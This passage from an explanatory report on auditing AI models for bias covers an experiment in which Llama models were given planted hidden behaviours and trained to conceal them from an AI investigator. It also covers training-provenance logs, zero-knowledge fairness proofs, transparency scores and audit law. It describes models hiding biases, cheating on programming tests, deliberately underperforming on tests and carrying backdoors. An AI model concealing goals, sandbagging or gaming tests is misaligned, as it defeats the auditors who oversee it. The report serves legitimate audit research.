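Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill or luck, and people can't repeat the search once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some of these behaviours are biases as this report defines them. One version gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy.

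The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that displayed it or on invented documents that described it. They used two methods to train the models not to confess. The weaker one only showed the model good examples of concealment, while the stronger one also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two planting methods and two concealment methods gives the 56 versions.

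The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any guess was right. The table shows the overall success rate for some of the tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs white-box access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
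| Continuing raw text, with a second model writing many prompts | no | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a second model's help | no | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a second model's help | no | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automatic testing tool | no | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

The second model was essential. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same three methods, it did no better than with chat alone.

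The effect of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target. With the weaker concealment method, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents, but made almost no difference for models trained on conversations. With the stronger method, the tools lowered success by about 4 percentage points for both kinds of model.

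The models' training also affected how well the other tools worked. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger concealment training. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

These results are discouraging for white-box audits, but they depend on the investigator's skill as well as the access. In one group of models that opposed AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which lists features in the model's activations, and 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. In another case, a sparse autoencoder pointed to programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the investigator asked only general questions about code. A more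 capable investigator might have made better use of that clue.

White-box tools didn't help find the model's favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, but when the model wrote the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how it treated people from different companies, and found the bias in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

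Although the successful methods count as black-box, they require more control over the model's input than many chat services allow. The results therefore only weakly support limiting auditors to an ordinary customer account. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an exercise in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

Planted behaviours are an imperfect substitute for natural ones. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of its internals, whereas a stereotype learned throughout pre-training may be more spread out and harder to find. The investigator also knew that each model had a hidden behaviour. But most natural biases haven't been concealed by training, which should make them easier to find. The main results come from a single base model, so even the ranking of the tools may not hold for other models.

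None of the tools let the investigator examine the training data. Access to it might have changed the results considerably, since Lamerton and Roger found that checking training data revealed a planted loyalty that black-box audits mostly missed.

### Keeping records of training

*Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu et al., 2026) points out that weights don't contain references to the data that shaped them. An auditor can estimate the connection after training with methods such as influence functions, but only the developer can record what happened during training. These provenance records include dataset documentation, signed logs and retained checkpoints.

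Dataset documentation describes where the data came from, who labelled it, what instructions the labellers had and what the filters removed. It has to identify an exact version, because websites and datasets change and earlier versions may disappear. If another language model wrote some of the data, the documentation should name that model. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that training on such data adds a second layer of unknown sources. An investigator would need to know which model wrote the data to check for subliminal learning.

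A signed log records each training step as it happens. An entry might contain the settings, the random seed, and hashes of the data and of the weights before and after the step. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash. Each entry also includes the previous entry's hash, so if someone alters entry 3, it no longer matches the hash in entry 4. The signature shows whose key was used to sign the entry.

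The company could still rewrite the entire log and sign it again. To prevent this, it can regularly give the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator. The outsider learns nothing about the data but can later check that the log hasn't changed.

If the developer has kept checkpoints, an auditor can measure the bias in each one to find when it appeared, much as Yahia and colleagues did for stereotypes. She can also load one checkpoint, repeat the next stretch of training from the log, and check whether the result matches the next saved checkpoint. Small differences between computers can change the result, so the developer has to control for them to get a match.

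Suppose there are 100 such stretches and the auditor repeats three chosen at random, which takes about 3% of the original computing. She has a 27% chance of catching at least one falsified stretch if the developer falsified ten, but only a 3% chance if the developer falsified one.

The records can answer questions that the weights alone can't:

| Question | Useful record |
|---|---|
| Did the analyst see group B's selection rates before choosing this model? | Log of every version trained and tested, with times |
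| Who approved the change to the labels? | Signed approval and the earlier version of the data |
| Did the bias appear before or after post-training? | Checkpoints from both stages |
| Did a biased chatbot write some of the training text? | Dataset documentation |

The first two rows concern intent, which even good records may not settle. A dishonest analyst could train five models on a private computer, choose the most biased, and then repeat only that run on the company's system. The company's log would be accurate but would omit the other four models. Investigators may therefore also need emails, access records and testimony.

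Hohensinner and colleagues suggest that provenance records could help separate bias inherited from data from bias due to the model's design or training. An investigator could use the records to decide which parts to change in an experiment. The experiment would still be necessary, because knowing that a dataset was used doesn't establish that it caused the bias.

### Proving a claim without revealing the model

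A company that won't show anyone its weights may still be able to prove something about them. First it makes a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The owner puts the weights w and a secret random number r through a public function and publishes the result:

c = commit(w, r)

Nobody can feasibly work out the weights w from the commitment c, and the owner can't feasibly find different weights that give the same c. The owner can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show an auditor that a statement about the committed weights is true, without revealing anything else about them.

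For a hiring model, the procedure could be:

1. The owner publishes c.
2. The auditor chooses test applications from both groups and sends them to the owner.
3. The owner runs the model and finds that it selects 31% of group A and 28% of group B.
4. The owner produces a proof that the weights committed in c give a gap of 3 percentage points on these applications.
5. The auditor checks the proof using c and the applications.

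The auditor can check a long calculation quickly because the software turns it into polynomials, using whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime p. If the owner falsifies a step, a polynomial that should be zero everywhere no longer is. A nonzero polynomial of degree d equals zero at no more than d of the p possible points, so a check at one random point misses the error with probability at most d/p. If d is a million and p has 77 digits, that probability is at most 1 in 10^70. In practice, security also depends on how hard the commitment is to break.

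If the owner fixes the model's weights before the auditor draws a random test sample, the owner can't adapt the model to the test. The sample then gives an estimate with an ordinary margin of error. Fixing the weights also helps against owners who switch models after an audit.

The owner still has to use the committed model for real decisions. *FairProof* (2024) addresses the problem of owners using different models for different customers. It ties every decision to one committed model and gives each customer a certificate of how fair the model is for inputs like theirs.

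### What the proofs cost

A proof can also cover training. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for this called ZKAudit. The developer commits to its training data, uses public random numbers to set the order of the examples, proves that each update to the weights followed the agreed procedure, and then commits to the final weights. Later, someone can ask for a particular check of the data or weights, and the developer publishes the answer with a proof.

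Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZKAudit on small image classifiers and a film recommender. Proving one training update on one image took up to 328 seconds, but checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. Using 1,020 flower photographs as the test case, they estimated that a demographic check of training data would cost $108. An audit that required training the recommender twice cost $8,456. They compared this with an average of $13 million for the financial audit of a large US company, but their recommender was far smaller than a large company's system.

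Proving every training step is still impractical for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites Kaizen, an earlier system that needs 882 seconds to prove one step for a network with 10.1 million weights. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about 102 days.

Later systems handle larger models by proving less about them. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper limit on a model's unfairness from its weights and summary statistics about the two groups, without running the model on individual applicants. Earlier methods had to prove the model's output for many separate inputs. The researchers estimate that one of these methods would need about four days for a network with 62,000 weights.

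A simplified calculation shows how such a limit works. Suppose a model multiplies years of experience by 0.1, then converts the result to a score between 0 and 1 with a standard S-shaped curve whose slope never exceeds 0.25. Two groups differ by 1 year in average experience, and everyone is within 2 years of their own group's average. The difference between the averages can change the score by at most 0.25 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.025. Variation within each group can add at most 0.25 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.05, or 0.1 for both groups. The groups' average scores therefore differ by at most 0.125, whoever applies, as long as the statistics are right.

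Liang and colleagues extend proofs to language models. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor picks some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on that text. For a fairness check, the auditor can compare the loss on two sets of text, one for each group. The system doesn't prove how a model was trained, although its name stands for "proof of training".

| System | What the owner proves | Largest model listed | Time to produce the proof |
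|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | Each training update, then an agreed check | 3.5 million weights | 328 seconds per image |
| Kaizen | Each training update | 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds per step |
| FairZK | An upper limit on unfairness | 47 million weights | 343 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | Loss on the auditor's text | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |

The last figure is for 512 tokens and excludes the commitment, which is made only once and would take about half an hour for a model of that size. Liang and colleagues calculated the figure by adding up separate timings of the main operations on artificial inputs, instead of timing a complete proof. The figure is good evidence that the approach could work at this scale, but a working audit may take longer.

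*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system that lets an owner prove it trained a decision tree under fairness constraints without revealing the tree or the training data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes training proofs tied to the data's provenance and a stated policy.

### What a valid proof leaves out

A proof can be correct even if the data is wrong. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAudit doesn't protect against poisoning. If a prejudiced recruiter rejected able applicants, a developer can prove that it trained on exactly those decisions, and the model will still be biased. The developer could also commit to a model with a backdoor and prove a small gap on ordinary applications.

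A fairness certificate also depends on the choice of test data. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes a method in which the owner commits to a dataset, adjusts the model until it meets a fairness standard on that dataset, and then proves that it does. If real applicants differ from the people in the dataset, the model may treat them less fairly than the certificate suggests, so auditors also need to check decisions about real applicants.

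The choice of measure also matters. FairZK limits the gap between groups' average scores, which matches the gap in selection rates if the system selects each person with a probability equal to their score. Many employers use a cutoff instead. If everyone in group A scores 0.51 and everyone in group B scores 0.49, the average scores differ by only 0.02, but an employer with a cutoff of 0.50 would select all of group A and none of group B.

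Verifying that a company uses the committed model can take a lot of computation, because each decision needs its own proof. This would probably be practical for an employer with a small scoring model, but much slower with a large language model. Zhang and colleagues cite a model with 13 billion weights for which proving one output took 15 minutes.

A proof covers only the statement the parties chose. Liang and colleagues caution that their certificates shouldn't be read as broader guarantees of safety or provenance. Someone who wants to know why an employer picked its cutoff, or how recruiters used the scores, needs other evidence.

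### What developers disclose

Few of these audits can happen unless developers share information, and many large developers share little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators. The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

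Companies disclosed least about a group of topics that included training data. The indicators include where the data came from, which other models a model derives from, and whether a third party has direct access to the data. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model.

Part of the fall since 2024 may come from changes to the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original indicators, and the mix of companies also changed. But some companies stopped disclosing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, gave figures for its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

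Developers that publish a model's weights aren't necessarily open about how they made it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights, but their average score on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* was 30. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did better, earning about five times as many points as the others for disclosures about the data, computing and other resources used to build models. Business customers may be better placed than the public to insist on such information.

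### Who can demand access

The right to demand access depends on the country and the type of system. Cen and Alur reviewed the main laws in 2024. Under the EU's data protection law, companies usually assess their own high-risk uses of personal data, but national authorities have broad powers to test whether companies comply. The authorities must limit their own handling of personal data to what is necessary and proportionate.

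The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year, and it gives researchers special access to data and systems. Once its postponed rules take effect, the AI Act will require high-risk systems to be assessed before they go on the market. Depending on the system and the available standards, the provider may be able to do the assessment itself instead of using an outside body.

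Requirements elsewhere give outsiders less access. Canada's federal institutions must complete a questionnaire about the risks of their own automated decision systems. California can require companies to submit risk assessments, but companies don't have to reveal trade secrets in them. The proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act would have required companies to send annual reports to the Federal Trade Commission, but Congress had not passed it when Cen and Alur wrote.

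Many of these laws therefore leave the first examination to the company or an auditor it hires. A regulator may be able to demand more if it has the staff and a reason to look. A rejected applicant has fewer options. Casper and colleagues note that EU law may entitle someone harmed by an automated decision to an explanation, but she would need much more than that to trace a bias through the training data.
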